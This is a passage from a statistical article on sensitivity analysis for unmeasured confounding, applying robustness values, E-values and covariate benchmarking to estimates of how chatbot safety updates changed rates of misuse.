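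*Country* stands in for language, school holidays and local events, all of which can shift traffic within weeks. It is much harder to argue, as the analyst must, that these shifts were at least as large as any that cut across countries, such as one caused by a new jailbreak that spreads worldwide. Some people also disguise their location, and they may misuse the system most.

A *subscription* may predict misuse because a paying user has given payment details and has more to lose from a ban. But users may cancel after repeated refusals, so the analyst should record the plan they had before the update. *Product* distinguishes, for example, a coding tool from a general chatbot, which typically receive different requests and different kinds of misuse. It works best as a benchmark for exposure if the developer updated its products on different dates.

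Time of day is a nearly useless benchmark for an unmeasured confounder's association with exposure. Two periods made up of whole days contain the same hours. Unless traffic patterns change, time of day will therefore have a partial R² with exposure close to zero, and even a confounder ten times as strong would be only very weakly associated with exposure.

These variables also move together. An advertising campaign may bring in users who are new, on the free plan and mostly from one country, and each covariate alone captures only part of that change. Benchmarking against the whole group is more cautious. Setting k_D and k_Y to 1 then assumes that all the unmeasured confounders together are no stronger than all the covariates in the group together.

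When an update reaches everyone on one date, its effect is estimated by comparing days. Past violations vary among conversations on the same day, but only the daily share of conversations from past violators can confound this comparison. Strezhnev therefore recommends adding the group average of each individual-level covariate to the regression and benchmarking against that average. In the study of sea levels and climate opinion, people's own party identification was a more conservative benchmark than the county averages. The reverse could be true in misuse logs, so an analyst would have to check.

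### Flexible models

Misuse may depend on account age and country in ways that a linear model misses. In the machine-learning version of the method, which Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues set out in *Long Story Short*, the bias is

|bias| = |ρ| · C_Y · C_D · S

The data determine S, and the other three terms describe the confounder. C_Y² is the share of the remaining variance in the outcome that the confounder explains, whatever the shape of the relationship. In a partly linear model, where the treatment has a single coefficient and the covariates can enter in any form, C_D² is R²/(1−R²) for the treatment, much as before.

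In a fully flexible model with a treatment that is either on or off, C_D² instead measures the proportional gain in average *precision*, which is 1 divided by the variance of the treatment given what the analyst knows. Suppose that, based on the covariates, every conversation has a 50 percent chance of coming under the update. The variance is 0.25 and the precision is 4. Suppose also that knowing the confounder would change that chance to 1 percent for a quarter of the conversations and 99 percent for another quarter, and leave it at 50 percent for the rest. The average precision would rise to about 52, which makes C_D² about 12. In the partly linear model, the same confounder has a C_D² of only about 0.9. Flexible estimates are far more vulnerable to a confounder that almost determines whether a conversation came before or after the update, as many things that change over time do.

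The remaining term, ρ, is the correlation between the errors that the omission causes on the outcome side and those it causes on the treatment side. If the treatment equals the square of a mean-zero, normally distributed confounder and the outcome depends on the confounder itself, the confounder predicts both perfectly but causes no bias, because such a variable is uncorrelated with its own square. Setting |ρ| to 1, its maximum, covers the worst case.

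*Long Story Short* applies the formula to 401(k) plans, retirement savings schemes run by American employers. In the partly linear model, eligibility raises a person's net financial assets by about $9,000. This estimate could be biased because firms that offer the plans may differ from the rest in other ways. Unmeasured firm characteristics could overturn the result if they were as strong as income, but not if they were a quarter as strong. The researchers consider confounding as strong as income implausible because salary drives most decisions about jobs.

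The choice of a quarter is a judgement, but the researchers support it with a second scenario that doesn't rely on a benchmark. Employers often match part of what workers save, up to 5 percent of salary. From three years of such payments, the researchers estimate that firm characteristics might explain 4 percent of the remaining variance in assets, and they assume 3 percent for eligibility. The bias could then reach about $4,200, and the lower confidence limit would still be about $2,500. None of the measured covariates had a |ρ| above one half, and using one half instead of 1 raises the lower limit to about $4,600. A developer could build a similar scenario for misuse, for example from the number of flagged conversations that relied on a known jailbreak.

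*Quantifying Omitted Variable Bias in Nonlinear Instrumental Variable Estimators* (Yen, 2026) extends these parameters and benchmarks to studies in which something like a random offer influences who takes up a treatment. In data from an American job-training experiment, the estimated benefit was robust for women but fragile for men.

The linear and flexible versions define k_Y differently, so anyone who moves between them needs to check which definition applies. *Long Story Short* defines it by how much the confounder adds to the explained variance once Xj is in the model, so its bound needs no λ. In the simulation above, where Z and X are equally strong, k_Y under this definition is 3. An analyst who assumed k_Y = 1 because Z and X are equally strong would calculate an adjusted estimate of 0.21, although the true effect is zero.

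## What happens when misuse is rare and comes from a few users?

The robustness value requires only a t-value and a sample size, so an outsider can calculate it from a developer's published figures. Williams and colleagues report suitable figures from a sample of ChatGPT traffic, in which GPT-5.2 helped with violent crime in 24.9 of every 100,000 replies. GPT-5.4, released about three months later, did so in 15.9, a fall of 36 percent.

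The two models differ in much more than how they refuse, so nobody can attribute the fall to a refusal update alone. Violent wrongdoing had the largest fall of the nine categories of disallowed content. Two others fell by less and six rose, including hateful content, whose rate more than doubled. Part of the fall in violent wrongdoing reversed a rise from 19.7 to 24.9 at the previous release. The figures can still illustrate how the method behaves when the outcome is this rare.

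### A robustness value of 0.28 percent

The GPT-5.2 sample holds about 200,000 conversations from 11 December 2025 to 31 January 2026, and the GPT-5.4 sample about 700,000 from 12 to 26 March. The classifier judged one reply per conversation, so the published rates imply roughly 50 flagged replies in the first sample and 111 in the second. Together that makes 161 in 900,000, or 17.9 per 100,000. With no covariates in the regression, the estimated effect is the difference between the two rates, 9.0 per 100,000, and the rest is arithmetic:

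standard error = √( 0.000179 × (1/200,000 + 1/700,000) ) = 0.0000339, or 3.39 per 100,000

t = 9.0 / 3.39 = 2.65

f = 2.65 / √900,000 = 0.0028

extreme-scenario value = f² / (1 + f²) = 0.0000078, or 0.0008%

RV = ½ ( √(f⁴ + 4f²) − f² ) = 0.0028, or 0.28%

The sample sizes are rounded, and they don't fit all the published rates. For GPT-5, Williams and colleagues list about 200,000 conversations and an extremism rate of 0.1 per 100,000, but a single flagged reply in 200,000 would give a rate of 0.5 per 100,000. Some rates may therefore come from larger samples than the ones listed. Even if the GPT-5.2 rate came from a million conversations, which would raise t to about 4, the robustness value would only rise from 0.28 to 0.30 percent. The standard error also assumes, for simplicity, the same variance in both periods. Without that assumption, t is 2.3.

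A robustness value of 0.28 percent looks hopeless next to the 13.9 percent of the Darfur study. But when an outcome is rare, every covariate has a tiny partial R² with it. If a covariate sorts conversations into groups with different risks of misuse, its partial R² with misuse is approximately

misuse rate × (variance of the risk across conversations ÷ square of the average risk)

The misuse rate here is 0.000179, so a covariate has to produce very large differences in risk before the product reaches even 1 percent. Nearly all the variance comes from which conversations the classifier happens to flag, and nothing in an ordinary log predicts that well.

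### An ordinary group and a concentrated one

Suppose the developer uses new accounts as its benchmark. In this invented example, they have three times the misuse risk of other accounts, and their share of traffic falls from 12 percent under GPT-5.2 to 10 percent under GPT-5.4. Their extra risk, averaged over the two periods, is about 30 per 100,000. A drop of two percentage points in their share therefore lowers the overall rate by about 0.6 per 100,000, which is under 7 percent of the fall. (At the higher risks of the GPT-5.2 period, it would be 9 percent.)

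The group's partial R² is 0.07 percent with the update and 0.005 percent with misuse, both well below the robustness value. A confounder would have to be about fifteen times as strong as this group, in its associations with both the update and misuse, to explain the whole fall in misuse. An analyst following the benchmarking procedure would probably report that the result is robust to unmeasured confounding.

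Suppose instead that 1 percent of traffic produces every flagged reply. Under GPT-5.2, about 2.5 percent of the conversations in this group end in a flagged reply. If the group's share of traffic drops from 1 percent to 0.64 percent and nothing else changes, the overall rate falls from 24.9 to 15.9 per 100,000 conversations, even though the new model has no effect.

This confounder's partial R² with the update is 0.03 percent, a ninth of the robustness value and less than half that of the new accounts. Its partial R² with misuse is 2.5 percent, nine times the robustness value and about 500 times that of the new accounts. In the notation of the benchmarking bounds, k_D is about 0.4 and k_Y is above 500, whereas analysts typically try values of one, two and three.

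The shift is also hard to notice because it involves about a third of one percent of traffic, while the harmless change in new accounts involved two percent. A developer that monitors its user mix by country, plan and account age could easily miss it, since people in the small group may look like everyone else on all three.

The confounder's position on the contour plot depends on how much traffic the misuse comes from. Each row below describes a group that produces all the flagged replies and whose share of traffic shrinks just enough to explain the whole fall.

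| Group's share of traffic before | Share after | Partial R² with the update | Partial R² with misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.4% | 0.34% | 0.23% |
| 1% | 0.64% | 0.03% | 2.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.064% | 0.003% | 25% |

All three rows lie on the line where the adjusted estimate is zero. The robustness value is the point on that line where the two strengths are equal, which here corresponds to a group with about 8.5 percent of traffic. If misuse comes from a smaller group than that, the confounder to worry about is far up the vertical axis and close to zero on the horizontal one. Cinelli and Hazlett offer the robustness value as a convenient reference point and the two-axis plot for examining particular confounders. The plot is essential for misuse logs, preferably with logarithmic axes, because linear axes would crowd all three rows against the left edge.

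It also helps to put the question in terms of traffic. A safety team may well have an opinion on whether the accounts behind most of the violent requests could have cut their activity by a third between January and March, while few people have one on whether a confounder explains 2.5 percent of the remaining variance in misuse. The one-third figure assumes that those accounts produced all of the flagged replies. If they produced four fifths, the cut would have to be about 45 percent for the same effect.

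### How concentrated is misuse?

Searches found no published figure for how chatbot misuse is distributed among accounts. Williams and colleagues could not calculate one because OpenAI removed account identifiers from the conversations before the analysis. Identifiers would probably not have helped much, because the sample was so sparse that it would seldom include two conversations from the same account. Anthropic's misuse reports describe individual operations, some of them large. This is consistent with a few users doing much of the harm, but the reports don't give those users' share of traffic.

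A developer with full logs could measure this directly by listing the accounts with flagged replies, calculating what share of all flagged replies the most active ones produced, and tracking those accounts' share of traffic across the update. Accounts selected for many violations in the weeks just before an update will tend to have fewer afterwards even without the update, because some of them had unusually many in those weeks. The analyst should therefore select the accounts from an earlier period and use the weeks just before the update only for comparison.

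Until someone publishes such a figure, the concentration of misuse is another unknown in the sensitivity analysis. Misuse cannot be concentrated in less than 0.018 percent of the traffic, because the flagged replies make up that share. At that limit, the confounder explains all the variance in misuse, and its partial R² with the update is 0.0008 percent, the extreme-scenario value.

### The E-value

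Epidemiologists often study rare outcomes and usually compare their risks as ratios. The E-value also expresses confounding as a ratio. In *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, VanderWeele and Ding (2017) ask how closely a hidden confounder must be linked to the treatment and to the outcome, once the analyst has adjusted for the measured covariates, to account for the whole association. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that is enough when both links are equally strong.

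The calculation starts from two ratios. RR_UD compares the risk of the outcome between the confounder's most dangerous and least dangerous categories. RR_EU compares how common a category is with and without the treatment, and takes the largest such ratio. A confounder with these strengths can change the observed risk ratio by a factor of at most

B = RR_UD × RR_EU / ( RR_UD + RR_EU − 1 )

To get the E-value, set both ratios to the same number E and require B to equal the observed risk ratio, RR. This gives E² = RR(2E − 1), and the larger root is

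E = RR + √( RR × (RR − 1) )

If the observed ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first. For violent wrongdoing the ratio is 15.9/24.9 = 0.64, its inverse is 1.57, and the E-value is 1.57 + √(1.57 × 0.57) = 2.5. So a type of user 2.5 times as likely to get a harmful answer, and 2.5 times as common under GPT-5.2 as under GPT-5.4, could account for the whole fall. VanderWeele and Ding also recommend calculating an E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to 1. The interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.89, which gives an E-value of 1.5.

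Unlike partial R², risk ratios don't shrink when the outcome is rare. But the E-value also uses a single number for two strengths, so it misleads in the same way when misuse is concentrated. The group that produces every flagged reply was 1.57 times as common under GPT-5.2, well below the E-value of 2.5. However, its RR_UD is infinite because everyone else's risk is zero. As RR_UD grows without limit, B approaches RR_EU, so an RR_EU of 1.57 is enough to explain away the estimate.

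The formula for B is more useful than the E-value here. New accounts were 1.2 times as common in the earlier period, so B cannot exceed 1.2 for them, however much more likely they are to misuse the chatbot. Even if they had produced all the misuse, the change in their share would have cut it by only 17 percent. An analyst can therefore rule out some explanations from the change in each group's share of traffic, without knowing who misuses the chatbot.

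In most other cases B overstates the bias. If the new accounts have three times the risk of other accounts, B is 1.125, but they distort the ratio by a factor of only 1.03. *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value* (VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur, 2019) acknowledges that the bound assumes the least favourable distribution of the confounder, and suggests avoiding the E-value when the confounder is known to be rare. That advice doesn't carry over to concentrated misuse, because even when a group has only 1 percent of traffic, the bias equals the bound when that group is responsible for all the misuse.

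### Objections to the E-value

The E-value is also only a transformation of the risk ratio, so two studies with the same ratio have the same E-value, even if one measured a dozen confounders and the other measured none. VanderWeele and colleagues concede this but reply that people can't do the conversion in their heads. They compare two imaginary studies that both find a risk ratio of 1.18, with confidence intervals that start at 1.04 and 1.12. Most readers would treat the two alike, although the E-values for those limits are 1.24 and 1.49.

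Critics disagree about whether the E-value makes findings look too robust or too fragile. *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* (Sjölander and Greenland, 2022) describes both views. John Ioannidis and colleagues argue that a high E-value gives little reassurance, since dozens of modest confounders could add up to a strong one. Richard MacLehose and colleagues call the calculation for unsuspected confounders "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia", because epidemiologists have rarely seen a plausible association collapse when someone discovered a new confounder.

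Sjölander and Greenland think both camps are right, and they use records of 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to show how. They asked whether people who had taken certain painkillers before their diagnosis were more likely to develop a psychiatric disorder. They treated 14 measured variables as the complete set of confounders, then hid some or all of them to compare the E-value with confounding of a known size. With all 14 hidden, the risk ratio was 1.24 instead of the true 1.15, a bias of 7 percent, and the E-value was 1.79.

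The hidden variables were far stronger than that on the E-value scale. RR_EU was at least 9.9 and RR_UD was 261. Putting correct guesses of both figures into the formula would have given a lower bound of 0.13 for the true ratio. Adjusting for the five most influential variables brought the actual bias below 1 percent, but the lower bound didn't rise above 1 until the analysis included 11 of the 14.

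The two ratios are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however few patients have them. This problem is likely to be worse in misuse logs. The most dangerous kind of user may be thousands of times as likely to get help with a violent crime as someone who only asks for recipes, so RR_UD is practically unlimited and an E-value of 2.5 offers no reassurance about it. The remaining question is how large RR_EU is for the users who do the harm.

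Another concern is how researchers use E-values. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020), in *Use of E-values for addressing confounding in observational studies*, collected 516 E-values from 87 papers. The median was 1.82 where researchers thought confounding was unlikely to affect their results and 1.88 where they thought it was likely, so the E-value seems to have had little influence on their conclusions about confounding.

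In reply, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values* (VanderWeele and Mathur, 2020) asks researchers to report the E-value for the confidence limit, name the confounders they have in mind, and compare the E-value with the strength of measured covariates. VanderWeele and Mathur say the approach works best when there is a single known unmeasured confounder, or when the study has adjusted for every known one. If three or four important confounders are unmeasured, they doubt that the data can give a reasonable estimate. A before-and-after comparison of misuse rates that doesn't adjust for who was using the system could easily leave out that many.

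### Counting days instead of conversations

Every calculation so far has treated the 900,000 conversations as separate observations. But all the conversations on a given day in these samples came from the same model, so Strezhnev's correction for group-level treatments applies.

To see why it works, split each conversation's outcome into the misuse rate for its day and the departure from that rate. Within a day, the departures average zero and the update doesn't vary, so the departures are uncorrelated with the update. They are also uncorrelated with any confounder that is constant within the day. Such a confounder can therefore explain only the part of the variance that lies between days. If η² is that part's share of the remaining variance, then

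partial R² with misuse across conversations = η² × partial R² with daily misuse rates

An analyst can find η² by regressing the original regression's residuals on day indicators. Dividing f by η then puts the confounder's two partial R² values on the same scale.

In the study of sea levels and climate opinion, which had 2,845 respondents in 932 counties, the correction multiplied f by 1.77. It mattered most for the extreme-scenario value, which had been uncomfortably close to 0.51 percent, the share of variance in exposure that party identification explained.

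The correction is much larger for the violent-wrongdoing figures. The two samples cover 52 and 15 days, or 67 in all. If days differ only by the luck of which conversations ended up in the sample, the share of variance between them is about 65/900,000, or 0.007 percent, and f rises by a factor of about 118. Dividing the t-value by the square root of the daily degrees of freedom gives the same answer:

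f = 2.65 / √65 = 0.33

RV = ½ ( √(0.0117 + 0.4332) − 0.1083 ) = 0.28, or 28%

With the more cautious t-value of 2.3, the robustness value is 25 percent. Either way, it has risen about a hundredfold, although the data and the estimate have not changed.

The analyst could go further and group the days into weeks. Strezhnev points out that in studies comparing groups before and after a single start date, repeated observations within each period don't vary in treatment either, and inflate the variance in the same way. For a model release, this reasoning gives no clear point at which to stop grouping.

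| Unit | Number of units | f | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 900,000 | 0.0028 | 0.28% |
| Day | 67 | 0.33 | 28% |
| Week | about 10 | 0.94 | about 60% |

With only two units, one before the release and one after, no variance remains and the robustness value goes to 100 percent. But this comparison can't separate the update's effect from the effect of anything else that changed at the time of the release. When an update has a single release date, a robustness value of 28 or 60 percent mostly reflects how the developer grouped its data.

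### The same answer in either unit

The choice of unit stops mattering once the analyst has a particular confounder in mind. Suppose a factor that varies from day to day explains 5 percent of the variance in which model was in use and 10 percent of the remaining variance in daily misuse rates. The ratio of the bias to the estimate is

√( 0.10 × 0.05/0.95 ) / 0.33 = 0.22

so the factor accounts for 22 percent of the fall. Across conversations, its partial R² with misuse is 10 percent of 0.007 percent, or 0.0007 percent. The f in the denominator is 118 times smaller as well, and the answer is again 22 percent. Strezhnev proves that the same holds for benchmarks. If the benchmark covariate is itself constant within each day, then a confounder one or two times as strong leads to the same adjusted estimate whichever regression the analyst runs.

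This also shows that the higher robustness value offers little protection against concentrated misuse. If the small group's share of traffic drops from 1 to 0.64 percent in one step between the two samples, and otherwise varies only by chance, its partial R² with the update is 0.03 percent across conversations but roughly 80 percent across days. In both cases, its partial R² with misuse is 2.5 percent, and the drop in its share accounts for the entire fall in misuse.

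The 28 percent figure also assumes that days differ only by chance. They almost certainly differ by more, given how much the rates drifted within the life of earlier releases. The GPT-5.4 sample covers too short a period to show such drift. If the true variance between days were twice what chance produces, the robustness value would fall to 21 percent. More importantly, t would drop to 1.9, and the fall in violent wrongdoing would no longer be statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

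An analyst who keeps the conversation as the unit of analysis therefore needs standard errors that allow for similarities among conversations on the same day. Strezhnev notes that nobody has yet extended the robustness value for statistical significance to such standard errors, or to any that allow for unequal variances. The robustness value for the estimate itself is unaffected. His simplest recommendation is to run the regression on group averages, weighted by group size, which for a safety update means one row per day. The developer can also avoid the question of units by running both models on the same logged prompts. In this case, that produced a similar fall in violent wrongdoing.

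### Daily averages of user traits

Only the daily averages of user traits can confound the estimate. Analysts usually prefer to work with individual conversations because they can then control for each user's traits, but this doesn't fully adjust for the averages, because a single coefficient has to describe both how a trait relates to misuse within a day and how its average relates to misuse across days, and these relationships differ.

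Suppose that on any given day, conversations from accounts with past violations have 200 more flagged replies per 100,000 than other conversations. That difference alone would make the misuse rate 2 per 100,000 higher on a day when such accounts made up one percentage point more of the traffic. But these accounts may become active together when a new jailbreak is circulating, and other people may try it too, so that the rate on such days is 5 per 100,000 higher. Because a log has thousands of conversations per day, the regression coefficient mostly reflects differences within days and is close to 200. The regression therefore removes 2 of the 5 and leaves the other 3 in the estimated effect of the update.

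Strezhnev's remedy is to add group averages, an approach he traces to a 1978 paper by the economist Yair Mundlak. This solves the problem because the daily share of past violators then gets its own coefficient. When he replaced the individual traits in the climate study with county averages, the estimated effect of exposure to rising seas fell from 0.095 to 0.084, which suggests that the original regression had left some confounding. The corrected robustness value fell from 12.7 to 10.9 percent.

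Group averages also make better benchmarks than individual traits. An individual trait always looks less strongly related to exposure than its group average does, by a factor equal to the share of the trait's variance that lies between groups. If past violators produce 2 percent of conversations and their daily share typically varies by 0.2 percentage points, that factor is about one five-thousandth. An analyst who assumes a confounder is as strongly related to the update as the individual record of past violations therefore assumes almost no confounding. With misuse, the error can go either way. A trait that predicts misuse well within days will look more strongly related to it than the trait's daily average does, which is why party identification was the harsher benchmark in the climate study.

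All of this assumes that the update doesn't change who uses the system on a given day. *Sensitivity Analysis for Clustered Observational Studies* (Huang, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2025) examines a case where the treatment may change who is in each group. It compares 38 American hospitals that hold a certificate for excellent nursing with 368 that don't. Before any adjustment, 32 percent of emergency surgery patients in the certified hospitals died, had complications or stayed unusually long, compared with 27 percent in the others. The certificate may attract sicker patients, so Huang and colleagues argue that researchers have to account for both patient and hospital traits.

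A new model can attract users in the same way, and stricter refusals can drive some of them off. The release then partly determines who uses the model in the days that follow, and the developer has to decide whether to count these arrivals and departures as part of the effect. To estimate the effect on the same users, the developer needs to adjust for traits it recorded before the release, which are missing for everyone who signed up afterwards.

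## When does comparison with measured covariates mislead?

In the hypothetical example, a confounder would have to be about fifteen times as strong as the shift in the share of new accounts to explain away the fall in violent wrongdoing. Critics have found problems with each of the three things that multiple depends on: who chose new accounts as the comparison, how precisely the logs measure their strength, and how the confounder relates to account age.

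### A short yardstick

A weaker benchmark gives a larger multiple. A developer that used time of day, which barely predicts exposure, could truthfully report that a confounder would have to be hundreds of times as strong to overturn the result. The person who picks the benchmark usually wants the result to hold, so they have an incentive to choose a weak one. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (McClean, Branson and Kennedy, 2024) describes the multiple as "open to potential abuse" for this reason, and offers no rule for choosing covariates because the right choice depends on the subject.

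Even honest researchers can get very different answers depending on which covariates they use for comparison. Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias when the Controls are Endogenous*, re-examine a study which found that American counties that spent longer on the frontier before 1890 vote more Republican today. When they compare the unmeasured factors with ten geographic and climate variables, the finding holds unless the unmeasured factors are at least 80 percent as strong. When they add state indicators to the comparison, the figure drops to about 30 percent, although the regression has the same controls and gives the same estimate. They don't consider the result more fragile at 30 percent, because the states explain so much that even a fraction of their strength is a lot.

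Cinelli and Hazlett recommend their bounds mainly for studies that can credibly claim to have measured the most important determinants of the treatment or the outcome. Since readers may doubt that claim, it helps if the analyst names the main benchmark before seeing the misuse figures and reports the strength of every covariate so that readers can choose their own benchmark.

These precautions don't help if even the strongest recorded covariate looks weak on average. *Applying Informal Benchmarking to the f-Sensitivity Model* (Slics, 2026), a bachelor's thesis, simulates a covariate with a strong link to the treatment over a narrow range of its values. The benchmark, which measures average strength, was 0.036 when that range covered rare values and 0.186 when it covered common ones, although the link's peak strength was the same. Slics uses a different measure from partial R², but partial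 R² is also an average. A trait that clearly distinguishes a few dangerous accounts can therefore look like a weak predictor of exposure.

### Noise in the benchmark

The benchmark's strength is also an estimate, and analysts rarely allow for its sampling error. McClean and colleagues build that error into the analysis by assuming

unmeasured confounding ≤ Γ × measured confounding

In the simplest version, measured confounding is the largest change in the estimated effect when the analyst drops one covariate. Γ is the size of unmeasured confounding as a multiple of measured confounding. The confidence interval for the effect accounts for estimating both the effect and the measured confounding from the data.

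In data on 5,000 births in Pennsylvania, babies of mothers who smoked weighed an estimated 272 grams less, with a 95 percent interval from 184 to 360. The parents' education was the strongest measured confounder. Dropping it changed the estimate by 47 grams, but the interval for that figure runs from 0 to 118. An analyst who treated the 47 grams as exact would conclude that the effect stays significant until unmeasured confounding is 184/47 = 3.9 times as large as the confounding from parents' education. With the uncertainty in the 47 grams included, the limit is about 3.

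Ignoring the error doesn't always make a result look more robust than it is. For values of Γ below 2, accounting for the error moved the interval's endpoint closest to zero further away from it. The two estimates come from the same births, so their errors can partly cancel.

Sampling noise affects the benchmark even in a log of 900,000 conversations, because the violent-wrongdoing figures rest on only 161 flagged replies. In the invented example, about 42 of them come from new accounts, so the 95 percent interval for the threefold risk of new accounts runs from about 2.1 to 4.3. Their partial R² with misuse then ranges from 0.0016 to 0.010 percent, and the multiple of fifteen becomes a range from about 10 to 26. Even a multiple of 10 seems safe, so the choice of benchmark matters far more here than the noise in it.

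### Overlap with the measured covariates

Basu (2023), in *Covariate Benchmarking for Sensitivity Analysis*, accepts the bias formula and the robustness value, and calls that part of the method "extremely innovative and useful". Basu objects to the next step, where the analyst turns a judgement such as "no stronger than account age" into an upper limit on the unmeasured confounder's partial R². This step assumes that the confounder is uncorrelated with the measured covariates, which is hard to defend in most studies.

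A small calculation shows how that step can fail. Suppose the benchmark and the confounder contribute equally to exposure, along with independent noise, and all three have a variance of 1. The benchmark and the confounder are equally strong whether or not they are correlated, so the analyst correctly sets k_D to 1.

| Correlation between confounder and benchmark | Upper limit from the formula | Actual partial R² with exposure |
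|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 14% | 43% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | none (the formula gives 129%) | 43% |

The formula is too cautious when the measured covariate and the confounder are positively correlated, but when the correlation is negative, the confounder is three times as strong as the formula's limit. In the negative case, the two variables push exposure in the same direction but tend not to occur together, so each masks part of the other's influence until the regression controls for one of them. This could happen in usage logs if a release drew in both newcomers and skilled evaders with old accounts.

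Basu goes further and argues that the analyst is left with a lower limit where an upper one is needed. Write c for the correlation between the confounder and the benchmark, given the other covariates. The theorem is

R²_{D~Z|X} ≥ k_D · f²_{D~Xj|X−j} · (1 − |c|) / (1 + |c|)

The proof mistakenly replaces √k_D − |c| with √k_D(1 − |c|), which is larger when k_D is below 1, so the theorem can fail for any confounder weaker than the benchmark. Suppose a confounder has a correlation of 0.5 with the benchmark and is related to exposure only through it. Its correlation with exposure is then half the benchmark's, so k_D is 0.25. Once the regression controls for the benchmark, the confounder is no longer associated with exposure, but the theorem implies that it still is.

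Nor does a lower limit rule out an upper one. The same algebra gives

R²_{D~Z|X} ≤ f²_{D~Xj|X−j} · (√k_D + |c|)² / (1 − c²)

which is finite as long as the analyst can put a ceiling below 1 on the correlation. When k_D is 1, a correlation of up to 0.3 multiplies the original limit by at most 1.9, one of up to 0.5 by 3, and one of up to 0.9 by 19. Basu allows that extra information could rescue the bound, and a ceiling on the correlation is information of that kind. So the objection is right that the original limit can fail, but the step can be repaired at a price. Basu proposes no replacement and leaves the search for one to future research.

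The alternative is to compare only the part of the confounder that the covariates don't predict. In the calculation above, the correct k_D for that part is one third when the correlation is 0.5 and 3 when it is −0.5, even though the full confounder is exactly as strong as the benchmark in both cases. Few people could guess these values from what they know about users.

How much this matters for misuse depends on the unit of analysis. Suppose skilled evaders produce 1 percent of conversations and new accounts produce 10 percent, with no overlap. If the unit is the conversation, the correlation between the two is only −0.03, because both groups are small, and the limit rises by about 7 percent. But their daily shares of traffic could easily have a correlation of −0.5 or stronger, for instance if the evaders are active on weekdays and the newcomers at weekends. An analyst who works with daily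 averages should therefore take Basu's objection much more seriously.

### The ratio economists use

Economists have a longer tradition of comparing measured with unmeasured influences. Altonji, Elder and Taber introduced it in 2005, in a study of Catholic schools, and Oster's coefficient of proportional selection, δ, extended it in 2019. To calculate δ, one first combines the measured covariates into an index, weighted by how well each predicts the outcome, and does the same for the unmeasured ones. Then

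δ = [ cov(D, unmeasured index) / var(unmeasured index) ] ÷ [ cov(D, measured index) / var(measured index) ]

Researchers calculate how large δ would have to be to reduce their estimate to zero. If it would have to exceed 1, they usually conclude that unmeasured factors are unlikely to explain the result, reasoning that these factors would have to matter more than everything measured.

Because of the outcome weights in this formula, δ can be 1 for a confounder much weaker than the covariate. Suppose one measured covariate and one confounder are uncorrelated and each have a variance of 1. If the confounder has half the covariate's effect on both the treatment and the outcome, the covariance and variance in the numerator are each a quarter of those in the denominator, so δ is 1. If only its effect on the outcome falls further, to a tenth of the covariate's, δ rises to 5 even though the confounder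 is now weaker.

Besides δ, Oster's method requires the researcher to state how much of the outcome the measured and unmeasured variables together could explain. A common rule of thumb is 1.3 times what the measured ones explain. This does limit the confounder's influence on the outcome, but it doesn't change what δ measures.

Comparison can also mislead when the measured and unmeasured variables are correlated. Researchers usually handle this by replacing the unmeasured variables with the part of them that the measured ones don't predict, but Diegert and colleagues report a proof that this can lead to wrong conclusions about robustness.

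### A ratio that allows for overlap

Their own ratio keeps the treatment and the outcome apart and leaves the confounder whole. In the notation used here, they start from the regression

D = π₁X + π₂Z + error

and define

r_D = sd(π₂Z) / sd(π₁X)

The ratio r_D compares the change in exposure associated with a typical difference in the unmeasured factors to the change associated with a typical difference in the measured ones, holding the other set fixed in each case. A second ratio, r_Y, does the same for the outcome. In the example where the two variables contribute equally to exposure, r_D is 1 whatever the correlation between them, so an analyst who judged them equally strong would enter the correct value.

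The analyst can then calculate the smallest r_D that could erase the estimate, which they call the *breakdown point*. Let F be R²/(1 − R²) for the measured covariates' prediction of exposure. For a given r_D, the confounder's partial R² with exposure is at most

r_D² · F / (1 − r_D²)

whatever its correlation with the covariates. If the confounder may also explain all the remaining variance in the outcome, it erases the estimate once this partial R² reaches the extreme-scenario value, E. Solving for r_D gives

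breakdown point = √( E / (F + E) )

The breakdown point is always below 1, even for a robust result, so the usual practice of looking for a value above 1 doesn't apply. Measured covariates that predict exposure well also lower the breakdown point, because an unmeasured confounder with even a small fraction of their strength would cause a lot of confounding.

If the confounder were uncorrelated with the covariates, the breakdown point would be √(E/F). The two formulas nearly agree when the breakdown point is small. For the violent-wrongdoing figures, with new accounts as the only covariate, both give about 10 percent. The multiple of fifteen is much larger, mainly because that calculation also limits the confounder's link to misuse, which the breakdown point leaves unrestricted. The scales also differ, since r_D compares standard deviations and k_D compares variances, so an r_D of 10 percent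 corresponds to a k_D of 1 percent.

The frontier study shows how much the conclusions from δ and r_D can differ. Besides voting and property taxes, the original researchers looked at whether people from former frontier counties are more likely to want cuts in public spending. They used Oster's method to conclude that unmeasured factors were unlikely to drive any of their results. But they had miscalculated δ, an error that Diegert and colleagues also found in several papers in leading economics journals. The table gives the corrected values. The last column also limits the unmeasured factors' influence on the outcome, by setting r_Y equal to r_D.

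| Outcome | δ needed to erase the estimate | Breakdown point, exposure only | Breakdown point, exposure and outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants less spending on the poor | 2.3 | 3% | 54% |
| Wants less welfare spending | 3.1 | 3% | 74% |
| Wants spending cuts to reduce debt | 2.6 | 6% | 84% |
| County property tax rate | 90.7 | 73% | 92% |
| Republican vote share | −23.3 | 80% | 96% |

Every value of δ passes the usual test (a negative value means the unmeasured factors would have to work in the opposite direction from the measured ones). By the new measure, the voting and tax results are still robust, but the survey results might not hold if unmeasured factors were 3 to 6 percent as strong as geography and climate.

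Diegert and colleagues give good reasons to expect overlap here. When they predicted each geographic variable from the other nine, the share explained ranged from 10 percent for land area to 89 percent for temperature, and a similar omitted variable would probably overlap with them too. But overlap can't explain why the survey results look fragile, because at breakdown points this low, assuming no correlation would hardly change the figures. That assumption does matter for the vote share, where the formula gives 135 percent without correlation and 80 percent with it.

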